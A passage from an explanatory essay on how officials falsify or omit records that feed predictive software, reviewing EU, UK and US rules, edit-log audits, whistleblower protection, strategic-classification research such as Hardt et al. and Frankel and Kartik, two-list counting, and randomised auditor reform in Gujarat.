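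The commander also easily meets all four conditions. When officers have discretion over how to categorize a crime, recorded crime is only loosely related to real crime. Changing a category takes only a few keystrokes and lets the commander avoid a humiliating briefing, but it doesn't make the street any safer.

Keeping the software's method secret from the public does not stop a police commander from altering records, because the commander learns at briefings which crimes count and supervises the people who enter them. Secrecy mainly hinders the people who might catch the commander. A burglary victim who knew that the software counted burglaries but ignored "unlawful entry" would have a reason to check which one the officer had written on her report.

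An agency could usefully keep some information from its own staff, such as which of a commander's files an auditor will pull next month, and still tell the public which records its software uses.

### Europe's rules on data and logs

The European Union's AI Act has detailed rules on data, but most of them aren't in force yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, because technical standards and national regulators weren't ready. The list includes software that assesses whether a person is likely to reoffend or qualifies for public benefits. Its policing entries concern individuals, so it may not cover software that only ranks streets for patrols.

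Public bodies that already have such software by then, and their suppliers, have even longer to comply, until 2 August 2030, unless someone significantly changes the system's design before that. Retraining a model on another year of records may not count as such a change, so a police force might retrain one several times before the rules applied.

The right to an explanation has applied since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* page. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying them don't apply until December 2027, so it's unclear how useful the right is until then.

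| Duty under the AI Act | Applies from | Would it reveal a deliberate omission? |
|---|---|---|
| Examine the training data (Article 10) | December 2027 | Possibly, if the developer investigates how officials made the records |
| Log the system's activity (Article 12) | December 2027 | Not without other evidence |
| Check input data and keep logs (Article 26) | December 2027 | Only if the agency investigates itself |
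| Assess the effect on people's rights (Article 27) | December 2027 | Probably not |
| Explain decisions (Article 86) | August 2026 | No |

The European Commission's *Article 10* text is the most promising provision. It requires developers to consider where the data came from, what they assume the data measure and which gaps need attention. They must also look for harmful biases, especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs, the feedback loop that performative prediction describes. A developer who did this thoroughly would have to state that the system uses recorded thefts to measure actual thefts, and might then ask who records thefts and who is blamed when the number rises.

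A less curious developer could probably comply without asking. The data must be complete and free of errors only "to the best extent possible", and the article does not require developers to compare the data with a second source. A vendor who had downloaded every report in a police database and removed the duplicates could argue that no more was possible.

The word "complete" can mislead honest researchers too. *Citizens' data afterlives* (Ratner and Thylstrup, 2024) follows a Danish project building a model to predict which children were at risk of maltreatment. The project trained the model on 173,044 referrals from a national archive, concerning 90,644 children. A data scientist on the project said one of its big advantages was having "complete data", because the archive covered the whole country.

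Denmark had created that archive in 2015, after scandals in which municipalities failed to act on referrals about children who were being sexually abused. The minister responsible hoped that a municipality with far fewer referrals than its neighbour would ask itself why. The archive was thus partly meant to reveal gaps in municipalities' work, but the model's developers treated its contents as the truth to learn from. The registers didn't record maltreatment itself, so the developers predicted whether the authorities would place a child outside the home within a year. Ratner and Thylstrup don't report that any municipality hid referrals. The project's researchers gave up testing the model on real cases because of doubts about whether it was legal.

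The Act's logging rule is much less useful here. *Article 12*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk systems to automatically record events relevant to monitoring how they work. A log might show that the software ranked a street fortieth one Tuesday in March, but it would miss a captain changing six burglaries there to unlawful entries the week before, because that happened in the police records system.

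Agencies need to keep these logs for only six months unless the system's purpose or another law requires longer, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. But in Los Angeles, the full extent of the misrecorded assaults, which went back to 2005, wasn't known until 2015. Article 26 also makes agencies responsible for ensuring that the input data they control is relevant and sufficiently representative. The agency is the right institution to hold that duty, but the people who carry it out may work for the commander who altered the records.

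Before using a high-risk system, public bodies must also assess how it could affect people's rights. The European Commission's *Article 27* page lists six things to describe, including whom the system may harm, how staff will oversee it and how people can complain. The list doesn't include how officials made the underlying records. An assessor could still describe altered records as a risk of harm, but an agency that wanted to avoid the subject could complete every part of the form without mentioning it.

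The July amendments could help investigators a little. Equality bodies and similar authorities can obtain documents kept under the Act by asking the regulator, which must get them from the developer or agency if necessary. These authorities could read what a developer wrote about the origin of its data, but they would need other powers to see the police's original reports.

More agencies and developers are now also allowed to use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to look for bias when no other data will do. A European police force could use such data to check for the pattern that Luh found in Texas, where troopers recorded the wrong race more often after failed searches. But under this provision, the force can't share the sensitive data and must delete them once it has corrected the bias. An outside researcher would need another legal route to repeat the test, and the force isn't required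 to run it.

### Britain and the United States

Under Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, central government departments are already expected to publish a description of each tool that significantly influences decisions about the public, including the data behind it. A journalist could learn from such a description that a tool was trained on a figure used to judge managers, and start investigating there. But the department writes the description itself and can leave out sensitive details. Local police forces may also publish records, but the government hasn't required them to.

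In April 2025, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21, which gave federal agencies a year to put safeguards in place for their "high-impact" AI. These include an impact assessment that covers whether the data are good enough for the purpose. A reviewer who examined the data seriously might discover an omission. However, the memorandum doesn't require a check against outside records, and it doesn't bind the city and state police forces that make most American crime records.

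The British and American rules have the same weakness as the European ones: they ask an agency or its supplier to describe the data. Outsiders can learn from a description that officials had the motive and opportunity to alter records, but someone has to examine the records to find out whether they did.

### Letting outsiders see the edits

Many computer systems already store evidence of altered records. Washington's police software logged every change to a report, but no unit was responsible for reading the logs. Giving an outside body, such as an inspector general, a daily copy would be fairly cheap, and it would prevent anyone in the department from later changing the log unnoticed. The time of each change, the old and new categories, and a code for the person who made it would be enough to find unusual patterns, so the copy wouldn't need victims' names at first.

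Honest corrections may lower an incident's category more often than they raise it, because officers may tend to start with the more serious category and revise it when they learn more. If 60% of changes across a police force are downward, a captain with 60 downward changes out of 100 is ordinary, but one with 95 deserves the outside body's attention. That captain might be the person to whom the force sends overclassified reports, so someone would still have to read a sample of the changed reports. Comparing the dates of the changes with the software's logs could also show whether incidents tend to disappear soon after a station gets a high score.

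A serious gap in an edit history is that it shows no changes if senior staff settled the category by phone before anyone entered it, as several Washington commanders described.

This gap also limits the value of publishing how often each district reclassifies crimes. Suppose two districts each have 100 thefts but count only 70. Officers in the first enter all 100 as thefts and later downgrade 30, so its reclassification rate is 30%. Officers in the second enter 30 under a lesser category from the start, so its rate is zero. The second district looks better although both have hidden 30 thefts, and publishing only the rate would encourage the first to copy it.

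Publishing the mix of categories at first entry alongside the rate would help, because a district with unusually few thefts and unusually many cases of "taking property without right" would stand out. Setting a target for the rate would be a mistake, because officers punished for reclassifying too much could stop correcting genuine errors. The figures are more useful as a reason to ask questions, which is how the Danish minister hoped municipalities would use the referral archive.

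### A signed account of the dataset

Agencies could also attach a short statement to any records they give a developer, explaining how they made the dataset and who was involved. For this problem, the most useful facts are often missing from technical documentation:

- who chooses the category, and who can change it later
- whether those people, or their managers, are judged by the totals
- which similar categories the dataset leaves out
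- when the recording rules, the managers' targets or the software changed

For Washington's theft records, an honest answer to the second question would have been that district commanders were judged on figures their own staff produced. A developer who read that would know to ask for the neighbouring categories too. For the Danish archive, the statement would explain that "complete" meant every municipality sent in its referrals, and that the archive could not be used to tell how many referrals a municipality had failed to register.

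A dishonest agency could still lie in the statement. But if a named official had to sign it, investigators would have somebody to question when it turned out to be false, and the signatory could no longer blame the software for the error. The record-keeper would answer for altering an entry, the signatory for what the agency told the developer about its data, and the developer for ignoring a warning in the statement. An official who followed the recommendation in good faith would have less to answer for than one who altered the records and then cited the resulting recommendation.

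### Protecting staff who speak up

When officials decide how to classify an incident over the phone, the people on the call may be the only witnesses. Much of what is known about downgrading in Washington comes from commanders' testimony and Sergeant Djossou's lawsuit. In New York, it comes largely from retired officers, who no longer had careers to risk. Serving officers know more about current practice, but they need a way to report it anonymously without going through the managers they are accusing. Washington's police staff said they had no reliable way to do this.

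Such reports can be mistaken or malicious, so investigators need to compare them with the edit history and the officer's original account. Specific reports are the most useful. An allegation that "everyone downgrades" is hard to check, but investigators need only an afternoon to test one that names a captain, a category and a month.

Legal protection for an officer who reports a superior may depend on which rule the superior allegedly broke. European whistleblowing law protects people who report breaches of the AI Act. But an officer who reports that a captain reclassified a burglary as an unlawful entry is describing a breach of police recording rules, committed before any software processed the data, and may have to rely on national law instead.

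## Training and scoring methods that expect manipulation

Edit logs and whistleblowers help investigators find altered records after those records have caused harm. Researchers have also tried to limit the harm in advance by changing how developers train a model or how much weight an agency gives each piece of data. Most of this work concerns people who change the information they give an institution in order to get something from it, such as a loan or a college place. A police commander is harder to guard against because he or she controls the labels as well as the features for a whole district.

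### Setting the bar higher than it should be

In *Strategic Classification*, Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) describe gaming as a contest between a "Jury" and a "Contestant". The Jury, such as a school's admissions office, first publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. The Contestant sees the rule and may then change their features from x to y, at a cost c(x, y) that both sides know. The Jury succeeds if its decision is right for the Contestant's original features.

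Acceptance counts as +1 and rejection as −1, so turning a rejection into an acceptance is worth 2. If the rule already accepts x, the Contestant's best response is to do nothing. Otherwise, it is to make the lowest-cost change that wins acceptance, if that cost is less than 2.

One of their examples is the number of books in a child's home, which is highly correlated with success at school. Suppose a school wants to admit children from homes with at least 50 books. A place is worth £200 to every family, and a book costs £5. A family will buy up to 39 books to get in, because 40 would cost as much as the place is worth. If the school sets the bar at 50, any family with at least 11 books can get in. If it sets the bar at 89, a family with 50 books will buy 39 more, but a family with 49 would need 40 and won't buy any. The school then makes every decision correctly, but families with 50 to 88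 books have to buy books they don't want to get a place they already deserved.

This works because the cost is what Hardt and colleagues call separable. It has the form c(x, y) = max{0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)}, so it depends on only two numbers, one for where the person started and one for where they ended up. For such costs the best rule is a simple threshold, and their algorithm finds a nearly optimal one by trying different thresholds on labelled examples and counting the errors left after people respond. They tested the algorithm on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. It beat a standard classifier even when spammers gamed the rule only a little and the assumed costs were partly wrong.

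Hardt and colleagues proved that with other costs, finding a nearly optimal rule is in general NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently for large problems. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) therefore also considers local optima, rules that no small change would improve. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) argues that separable costs are unrealistic because they make changing between any two sets of features free in at least one direction. That is harmless for books, which anyone can throw away, but an officer could get into trouble for recording a theft as a burglary or a burglary as a theft.

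The bigger difficulty for public records is that the Jury learns from examples with true features and correct labels. Suppose an inspectorate wants to visit police stations that receive 60 or more complaints a year, because past inspections found serious problems at that level. Suppose also that station commanders will hide up to 19 complaints to avoid a visit, but consider hiding 20 too risky. The inspectorate should then visit every station that records 41 or more. A station with 60 complaints would still record 41 after hiding 19 and be visited, while a station with 59 could record 40 and avoid a visit.

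If every station was already hiding 19 complaints when it made the training records, serious problems would seem to begin at 41 recorded complaints. The inspectorate would subtract another 19 and visit stations that recorded 22 or more. Some of those stations would have as few as 41 real complaints, because the inspectorate had corrected for the same gaming twice. If the labels came from the stations' own internal reviews instead of outside inspections, commanders could also clear themselves of serious problems, and the model might find no link between complaints and serious problems.

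Recent theory has done little to close this gap. In *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026), people arrive one at a time and can still change only their features. *The Active and Noise-Tolerant Strategic Perceptron* (2025) allows some labels to contradict the best rule, but their share can be only about as large as the extra error the learner will accept. That limit would be too low for a district where officers leave out 30% of incidents. *Conservative classifiers do consistently well with improving agents* (2025) calls learning from noisy data among strategic people "understudied".

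### Making it pointless to hide data

Some people leave out information instead of changing it. American college applicants can usually submit scores from either the SAT or the ACT. An applicant who took both and did badly on one can send only the better score, and then looks the same as someone who took only one test. As in Dye's argument about silent districts, hiding works because some people have an innocent reason for the gap. If every applicant had taken both tests, the college could reject any application with a missing score.

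Suppose 100 applicants took only the ACT and did well, and 60 of them deserve a place. Another 80 did well on the ACT but badly on the SAT, and 20 of them deserve a place. A college that expects honesty would accept everyone with only a good ACT score and reject everyone who also has a bad SAT score, expecting 60 mistakes. But all 80 applicants with a bad SAT score can hide it and get in, which raises the total to 100 mistakes. The college would do better to reject all 180 applicants, which would cause 80 mistakes.

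*Classification with Strategically Withheld Data* (Krishnaswamy, Li and colleagues, 2021) introduces three ways to train a model so that nobody gains by hiding data.

- **Min-Cut** makes the college's calculation for every combination of features at once. It treats each combination as a point in a network and looks for the division into "accept" and "reject" that causes the fewest mistakes in the training data. An infinitely costly link rules out any division that would let someone move from "reject" to "accept" by hiding a feature.
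- **Hill-Climbing** uses several smaller models, each of which needs a particular set of features and rejects anyone who lacks one. A person gets in if any of the models accepts them, so hiding a feature only reduces their chances. Training takes the models in turn, fitting each one to the cases that all the others reject, until the results stop improving.
- **Incentive-compatible logistic regression** adds up weighted features, like an ordinary risk score, but allows no negative features or weights. A missing feature counts as zero, so leaving one out can never raise the score. For a feature that counts against people, such as missed payments out of ten, the developer can include the payments made on time instead.

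The researchers tested these methods on credit applications from four countries. They used equal numbers of good and bad applicants, so guessing would be right about half the time. They also deleted 20% of the values at random to create gaps unrelated to manipulation. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions when the models could use every feature, with numerical features sorted into bands.

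| Method | Australia | Germany | Poland | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary logistic regression, honest applicants | 80.9 | 65.9 | 78.3 | 69.7 |
| Ordinary logistic regression, applicants hide data | 72.3 | 55.4 | 50.3 | 50.1 |
| Incentive-compatible logistic regression | 80.5 | 65.3 | 77.3 | 66.7 |
| Hill-Climbing, using four selected features | 79.4 | 63.2 | 69.4 | 64.9 |
| Min-Cut | 53.4 | 50.3 | 49.9 | 55.0 |

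When applicants in Poland and Taiwan hid data, the ordinary model did no better than guessing. It filled each gap with an average or typical value, so anyone with a worse value had a reason to leave it out. The incentive-compatible version scored at most three percentage points below an ordinary model used on honest applicants. Min-Cut failed because there were so many features that few of the combinations had appeared in its training data. With only four features, each grouped into bands, it did about as well as the other two methods.

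These results are encouraging, but they depend on the stated assumption that the historical examples contain truthful features and the right decisions, and that people start hiding information only once the model is in use. Krishnaswamy and colleagues leave untruthful training data to future work. They also acknowledge that their methods may hurt people who have less data through no fault of their own, such as immigrants without a credit history. In the college example, all 60 deserving applicants who took only the ACT lose their places.

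These methods are useful against powerful officials because they remove the benefit of hiding a feature, regardless of how risky hiding is or how many people do it. For example, a police force that scores use-of-force reports for review could treat an empty injury box as at least as serious as the worst injury, so officers would gain nothing by leaving it empty. But officers could still falsely write "none", and if nobody recorded an assault, there would be no report to score.

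False labels would undo the benefit even if every officer recorded injuries honestly. Suppose misconduct occurred in 40 of 100 cases with an injury and 10 of 100 cases without one, but investigators protected their colleagues and upheld only 10 complaints in each group. A model trained on upheld complaints would give injuries no weight, so officers would have no reason to hide them.

### Giving manipulable data less weight

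When an agency can't stop people from manipulating a figure, it can give the figure less weight. Suppose a ministry gives schools extra staff for pupils with special needs. Two schools each have 50 such pupils. One head teacher reports 50, while the other exaggerates, by more when each reported pupil brings in more staff. If every reported pupil counts fully, the second head adds 20 and gets staff for 20 pupils who don't exist. If each counts half, the head adds only 10 and gets staff for five, so halving the weight cuts the error to a quarter. The drawback is that a school with ten more pupils who need help gets staff for only five more.

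Frankel and Kartik (2021), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, work out how to balance these two effects. Let η be what someone would report without any incentive to exaggerate, γ that person's readiness to game, m how easy the data are to manipulate, and β the weight that the decision-maker puts on the report. The report is

x = η + mβγ,

and the decision-maker allocates βx + β₀, trying to match η. The constant β₀ corrects for the average exaggeration. In the simplest case, η and γ are unrelated, and m and both variances equal 1. The average squared error is then

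(1 − β)² + β⁴.

The first term is the loss from responding too little to real differences, and the second is the loss from rewarding people who game more than others do.

| How the agency chooses the weight | Weight β | Too little response | Reward for gaming | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trains on data from before anyone gamed | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Retrains until the weight stops changing | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
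| Commits to the best weight | 0.59 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| Ignores the reports | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In this case the naive weight of 1, which would be right if nobody gamed, does no better than ignoring the reports. Retraining achieves most of the possible improvement. When the agency uses a weight of β, comparing the reports with the truth gives a best-fitting weight of 1/(1 + β²). A weight of 0.68 is performatively stable because the formula gives 0.68 again, so retraining leaves it unchanged.

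The agency can do still better by lowering the weight below 0.68. That value best fits the current reports, so a small cut barely worsens the fit, but it reduces gaming and makes the reports more informative. Cutting the weight by 0.01 adds about 0.0004 to the error through poorer fit and removes about 0.006 by making the reports more accurate. Each further cut helps less, and cuts below 0.59 increase the error.

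The ministry has to commit to the lower weight because it will later be tempted to raise it. Once the weight is 0.59 and schools exaggerate less, their reports have a predictive value of 0.74. An analyst who looked at the new data would recommend a weight of 0.74, which would reduce the error until schools noticed and started exaggerating more. If schools expect the ministry to take this advice, they won't exaggerate less in the first place.

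Frankel and Kartik's slides, *Improving Information*, include government targeting among the settings where the decision-maker can commit. A government has the advantage of not losing out to competitors, as a bank would if it made less use of credit data than they did. But a minister can't easily bind a successor, and an auditor might ask why the ministry was ignoring evidence that its own staff considered reliable. Routine retraining would also undo the commitment without anyone deciding to break it. A ministry could write the weights into regulations for several years, but it would then be slow to correct honest mistakes.

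Lowering the weight makes sense only if some people game more than others. If every school exaggerated by the same amount, the ministry could subtract that amount and keep the full weight. A higher weight can even be better if the decision-maker values the ability to game. For example, a college might want students who are good at preparing for tests.

A police force can work out a report's predictive value only if someone knows the true figures. Suppose a model uses this month's recorded thefts to predict next month's, and a commander leaves out a third of the thefts in both months. The two figures will agree well, so ordinary training will give recorded thefts a high weight however many the commander hides.

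A police force could still use the general idea without calculating an exact weight. Frankel and Kartik suggest cutting the weight most for the data that is easiest to manipulate. Its chief could judge commanders more by homicides, which are hard to hide, and less by thefts. That would give commanders less reason to downgrade thefts, so the theft records might improve for every other use too. But it would also give them less reason to prevent thefts.

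### Measuring the cost of manipulation in Kenya

An agency that wants to account for gaming needs to know how easily people can change each feature. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, measured this in a field experiment in Kenya, where many lenders use people's phone activity to decide how much to lend them. The paper describes a news story about a fraudster who studied one lender's decisions for months using 30 SIM cards, then took $30,000 in one day.

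An earlier version of the paper, *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (2023), describes the design in more detail. The team recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi and asked them to keep an app on their phones for about 16 weeks. The app recorded calls, texts and other behaviour, and gave each person a weekly challenge. In some weeks people received a fixed payment whatever they did, which showed how they normally used their phones. In other weeks the app paid them for a randomly chosen behaviour, for example 12 Kenyan shillings for each incoming call.

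People responded much more to some rewards than to others. An extra US cent for each text sent led to about 25 more texts a week, while an extra cent for each person called during working hours led to half a call more. Incoming messages and calls were harder to manipulate than outgoing ones, and complicated measures, such as how much a person's call lengths varied, were harder still. People near the top of the range for gaming ability found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as those near the bottom.

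The researchers then trained two kinds of rule to guess characteristics such as income. They trained the ordinary rule on people's normal behaviour and the robust rule on how they expected people to behave once they had a reason to game it. If C is a matrix describing how hard behaviours are to manipulate and β is the list of the rule's weights, a person whose normal behaviour is x will shift to x + C⁻¹β. The robust rule uses the weights that give the smallest average error after that shift.

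In the final weeks, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings to people whose phone use made them look like, for example, high earners. The researchers randomly assigned each person a rule and whether they could see it. Those who could see the rule got the exact formula and a calculator that showed what different behaviour would earn. Disclosure reduced the ordinary rule's performance by 23%, but the robust rule's by only 9.3%. The robust rule therefore reduced the loss from full transparency by 59%, with a standard error of about 19 percentage points. In the earlier version of the paper, the losses were 17% and 6%, so the size of the benefit depends partly on the analysis, but the robust rule lost less in both versions.

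People who couldn't see the rule often guessed wrong about it. Those trying to look rich tended to make fewer calls and send more texts, but the ordinary rule rewarded the opposite. These changes could have been due to chance. The result supports the argument that secrecy can limit gaming among people who have little chance to learn the rule. That argument wouldn't apply to the fraudster with 30 SIM cards, or to a commander, who already knows which crimes count.

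The robust rule did not always help much. The 2026 online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* uses the researchers' model to estimate how far off the guesses would be, in dollars of reward. For income, disclosure would raise the typical error from $3.57 to $3.88 under the ordinary rule, but only from $3.58 to $3.59 under the robust one. For intelligence, all four figures lie between $4.97 and $4.99. Phone use also predicted both characteristics poorly, explaining only about 3% of the differences between people.

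Björkegren and colleagues also simulated an agency that keeps retraining its rule. The first rule had an average squared error of 0.27 on the training data but nearly 4,000 once people responded. Retraining put less weight on the most easily manipulated feature, and the error fell to 626. The next retraining restored the weight, and the error rose to over 4,300. The rules were still swinging back and forth after 1,000 rounds. The robust rule had an error of 1.94, or about 11 if the agency badly misjudged how hard the features were to manipulate. The researchers chose a severe case, but it shows that even a wrong estimate of that difficulty can be much better than none.

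Police forces would struggle to copy the experiment. Björkegren and colleagues measured income and intelligence before offering people rewards for appearing rich or clever, and the app recorded what people did, so someone who wanted to look like a frequent caller had to make the calls. A police commander can change the record without changing anything on the street, and the model's labels come from the same records. Washington also has only seven police districts, too few to estimate precisely how willing each commander is to downgrade crimes.

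The researchers' method can work where a rule is already in use, but only if someone varies the incentives at random. A police chief could leave thefts out of performance reviews in randomly chosen districts for three months and see whether recorded thefts rose. A rise would suggest past downgrading, though real thefts might also rise if commanders stopped trying to prevent them. Asking people how they would respond to a reward is cheaper. In the appendix, costs estimated from hypothetical survey questions gave about four-fifths of the robust rule's predicted benefit for income. But police officers have a reason not to tell their chief how readily they would falsify a report.

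### Dropping and merging features

Agencies seldom rebuild a scoring system from scratch. A simpler response to gaming is to remove the features that people manipulate most, as the American government has done in Medicare Advantage, the part of Medicare that private insurers provide. The government pays insurers more for sicker patients, so insurers hire contractors to search patients' charts for extra diagnoses, a practice called upcoding. *Strategic Feature Selection* (Kaur, Patil and colleagues, 2026) cites a projection that upcoding would cost the government an extra $40 billion in 2025.

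Insurers that upcode are contractors who add entries to get more money, while a police commander usually removes entries from records to avoid blame. But both know how the rule works and deal with it year after year, so an insurer resembles a commander more than a loan applicant does.

The agency that runs Medicare has removed diagnoses that it considered easy to inflate, including angina and a form of malnutrition, from its payment formula, and has given related diagnoses the same weight. Suppose the payment for a patient with diabetes is $1,000, or $3,000 if there are complications, and half of all diabetic patients have them. An insurer earns an extra $2,000 by finding a complication in a patient's chart. If the government instead pays $2,000 for every diabetic patient, it spends the same in total and the insurer gains nothing by looking. However, an insurer with unusually sick patients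 then gets too little.

Kaur and colleagues show that removing features just because they are easy to manipulate is generally a mistake. When a model loses one feature, it puts more weight on others that carry similar information. If those are just as easy to inflate, the removal makes the model less accurate and gives the government little protection against manipulation. Removing a diagnosis makes more sense when a less manipulable substitute is available. Which features to remove also depends on ridge regularisation, a standard technique that shrinks all the weights towards zero and so weakens the incentive to game any one feature. An agency that picks the features before deciding how much to shrink the weights can end up with the wrong set.

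Their algorithm makes both choices together. In a test on health payments, it resisted gaming much better while keeping most of the accuracy of a model with every feature. The researchers simulated the upcoding in the test, though they based it on patterns documented among real insurers. They also assume that the government has data from before insurers had a reason to inflate diagnoses, or from a programme where insurers had no such reason.

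Police forces often lack such data. In New York, nearly a third of the officers who retired before CompStat knew of altered reports. Removing features could also backfire. If software stopped using thefts because officers downgrade them, it might rely more on burglaries, which officers can record as separate thefts and unlawful entries.

Giving related categories the same weight is more promising, and it could work for labels as well as features. Suppose a district has 100 thefts and officers record 40 of them as "taking property without right". A count of thefts alone would be 60, but a count of both categories together would still be 100. A commander can't lower the merged count by moving crimes between the two. Burglary and unlawful entry could be merged in the same way. The merged count would mix serious crimes with minor ones, so it would suit a patrol map better than a measure of serious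 crime. Merging also doesn't help when an officer records an assault as a sick person going to hospital, or doesn't record it at all.

### When manipulation is cheaper for some

In the book example, every family could buy up to 39 books. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) examines what happens when some people can afford more manipulation than others. Suppose rich families would still buy up to 39 books but poor families would buy at most nine, and the school must set the same bar for both. The school wants to admit families that had at least 50 books before buying any. If it sets the bar at 75, rich families that started with as few as 36 get in, while poor families that started with as many as 65 don't.

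Lowering the bar admits more unqualified rich children, and raising it excludes more qualified poor children, so no single bar removes both errors. Hu and colleagues prove that in their model the best rule for the institution always makes both kinds of mistake, even if it knows exactly how hard manipulation is for each group. So although Hardt and colleagues show that the Jury can get close to the best possible result, that result may itself be unfair.

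Helping the poorer group to compete can harm it. If the school subsidised books for poor families, it would have a reason to raise its standard, and families in both groups might then have to spend more to meet it. Hu and colleagues found cases where a subsidy improves the institution's results but leaves both groups worse off. In many of these cases, everyone would have preferred that manipulation be impossible.

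Manipulating records is easier for a commander with loyal supervisors and no scruples than for one whose officers would object. Suppose two districts each have 100 thefts, and officers record 60 in the first and all 100 in the second. If the software assumes that every district hides 20% of its thefts, it divides both figures by 0.8 and estimates 75 thefts in the first district and 125 in the second. Residents of the first district then get fewer patrols than they should. The second district's commander hid nothing, but the estimate for that district includes 25 thefts that never happened, which gives the commander a reason to start downgrading too.

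## Audits, second sources and automatic recording

To correct each district's figures fairly, an agency has to know how much that district leaves out. It can't learn this from the district's own records, so someone else has to observe the same events.

### Counting with two lists

Hospitals treat many assault victims, and their staff have no stake in a police commander's figures. Suppose the police in one district recorded 70 assaults last month, the hospital recorded 60, and 42 appear on both lists. The police recorded 42 of the hospital's 60 cases, or 70%. If they also recorded 70% of all assaults, their 70 records imply a true total of 100:

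total = police list × hospital list ÷ overlap = 70 × 60 ÷ 42 = 100.

Ecologists use the same formula to estimate fish populations. They mark one catch, release it, and count the marked fish in the next one. In the assault example, the two lists together contain 88 different assaults, so the formula implies another 12 that neither the police nor the hospital recorded. Chance alone would typically make the estimate wrong by about five.

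This could correct the ranking of the two districts described earlier, where A recorded 70 of its 100 incidents and B recorded all 80 of its own. If B's hospital treated 48 victims and the police had a record of every one, the estimate for B would be 80, and A would rank first again.

The formula works only if the lists are independent, meaning that the police are equally likely to record an assault whether or not the victim goes to hospital. Officials who omit records on purpose can easily break this assumption. An officer takes less of a risk by ignoring a punch that left a bruise than one that broke a jaw, and the bruised victim is also less likely to see a doctor. The hospital's list then contains mostly assaults that the police recorded too. If the overlap rises to 50, the estimate falls to 70 × 60 ÷ 50 = 84, and A still ranks above B, but only just.

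The estimate can also be too high. A commander who is held accountable for serious assaults may downgrade the ones that put people in hospital. If that cut the number of shared cases from 42 to 35, the estimate would rise to 120. Poor matching can have the same effect. An analyst who misses seven of the 42 shared cases because of misspelt names also gets 120. Making separate estimates for severe and minor injuries reduces the problem, and a third list, such as ambulance call-outs, can help show whether two of the lists overlap more than they should.

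Burglary figures can be checked against insurance claims, which cover some burglaries, and emergency calls, which cover more, but not against hospital records. Washington's police objected to the use of emergency calls because what a caller reports often differs from what officers find.

### Telling false reports from real change

Sometimes a suspicious change in the figures is real. American insurers who report more illness among their Medicare patients say they provide better care and find conditions that other doctors miss. *Estimating Misreporting in the Presence of Genuine Modification* (Zapzalka, Chang and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to check whether the extra illness is real. The method relies on consequences of real illness, such as a higher risk of death, that a false diagnosis doesn't have.

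Suppose that in honest data, 40% of patients with a certain illness die within a year, against 10% of similar patients without it, a gap of 30 percentage points. Among one insurer's patients, the figures are 34% and 10%, a gap of 24 points. The missing 6 points are a fifth of the expected 30, which suggests that a fifth of the insurer's diagnoses are false. The general formula is

share of reports that are false = (τ′ − τ) ÷ δ′.

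Here τ (tau) is the gap in the suspect data. The other two quantities are gaps predicted from the honest data, τ′ for the kinds of patients whom the insurer reported as ill and δ′ (delta) for the kinds it reported as healthy. Both predictions are 30 in the example, but they would differ if the illness were deadlier for older people and one group were older.

The method needs data from a time or place where nobody had a reason to lie. It assumes the illness is equally dangerous for similar patients in both datasets, and that insurers never leave out a real case that would earn them money. It also assumes the data include everything that affects both the illness and the risk of death, which no statistical test can confirm.

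The researchers first tried the method on simulated loan applications, built from data on 30,000 real credit card customers, in which some applicants lied about having a job. The estimates centred on the true rate of lying, 20%, regardless of how many applicants had really found work. A rival method confused new jobs with lies. Software that searched for unusual records also failed, because a false claim to have a job looks ordinary. The estimates became much noisier when having a job made little difference to the outcome.

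Nobody knew the true rate of false diagnoses in the Medicare data, so Zapzalka and colleagues compared diagnoses that earn insurers money with ones that don't. The estimated rate of false reports was clearly above zero for two diagnoses that affected payment and statistically indistinguishable from zero for two that didn't. One of the paid diagnoses was the malnutrition diagnosis that the government later dropped. The researchers also examined five insurers separately for the other paid diagnosis, and two had rates that chance couldn't easily explain.

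This evidence is promising, but it has another possible explanation. An insurer that sends nurses to patients' homes may find real cases that are milder and less deadly, and the method would count some of them as false. The unpaid diagnoses only partly check for this, because an insurer has more reason to search for illnesses it is paid to record.

A police force could adapt the method to look for downgrading. Suppose that where officers are under no pressure, hospitals admit 5% of victims of minor assaults and 45% of victims of serious ones. If hospitals in another district admit 9% of the victims whose assaults police recorded as minor, about a tenth of those assaults were probably serious, since 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 45% = 9%. The calculation estimates the rate of downgrading for a whole district but doesn't identify the false records. It also can't detect assaults that nobody recorded.

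### Changing who pays the auditor

An auditor can check individual records, but many auditors depend on the people they audit. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with a high potential to pollute have had to submit yearly environmental audits since 1996. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

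Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator. They randomly chose about half of 473 plants for a new system with several parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, whatever the audit found.
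- Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings best matched the repeat tests earned 52,500 rupees, while the least accurate earned 35,000.

Towards the end of the experiment, the colleges also tested plants under the old system. For particles from boiler chimneys, auditors reported 7% of readings as above the legal limit, while the colleges found 59% above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, low enough to show the plant as legal but not so low as to look suspicious.

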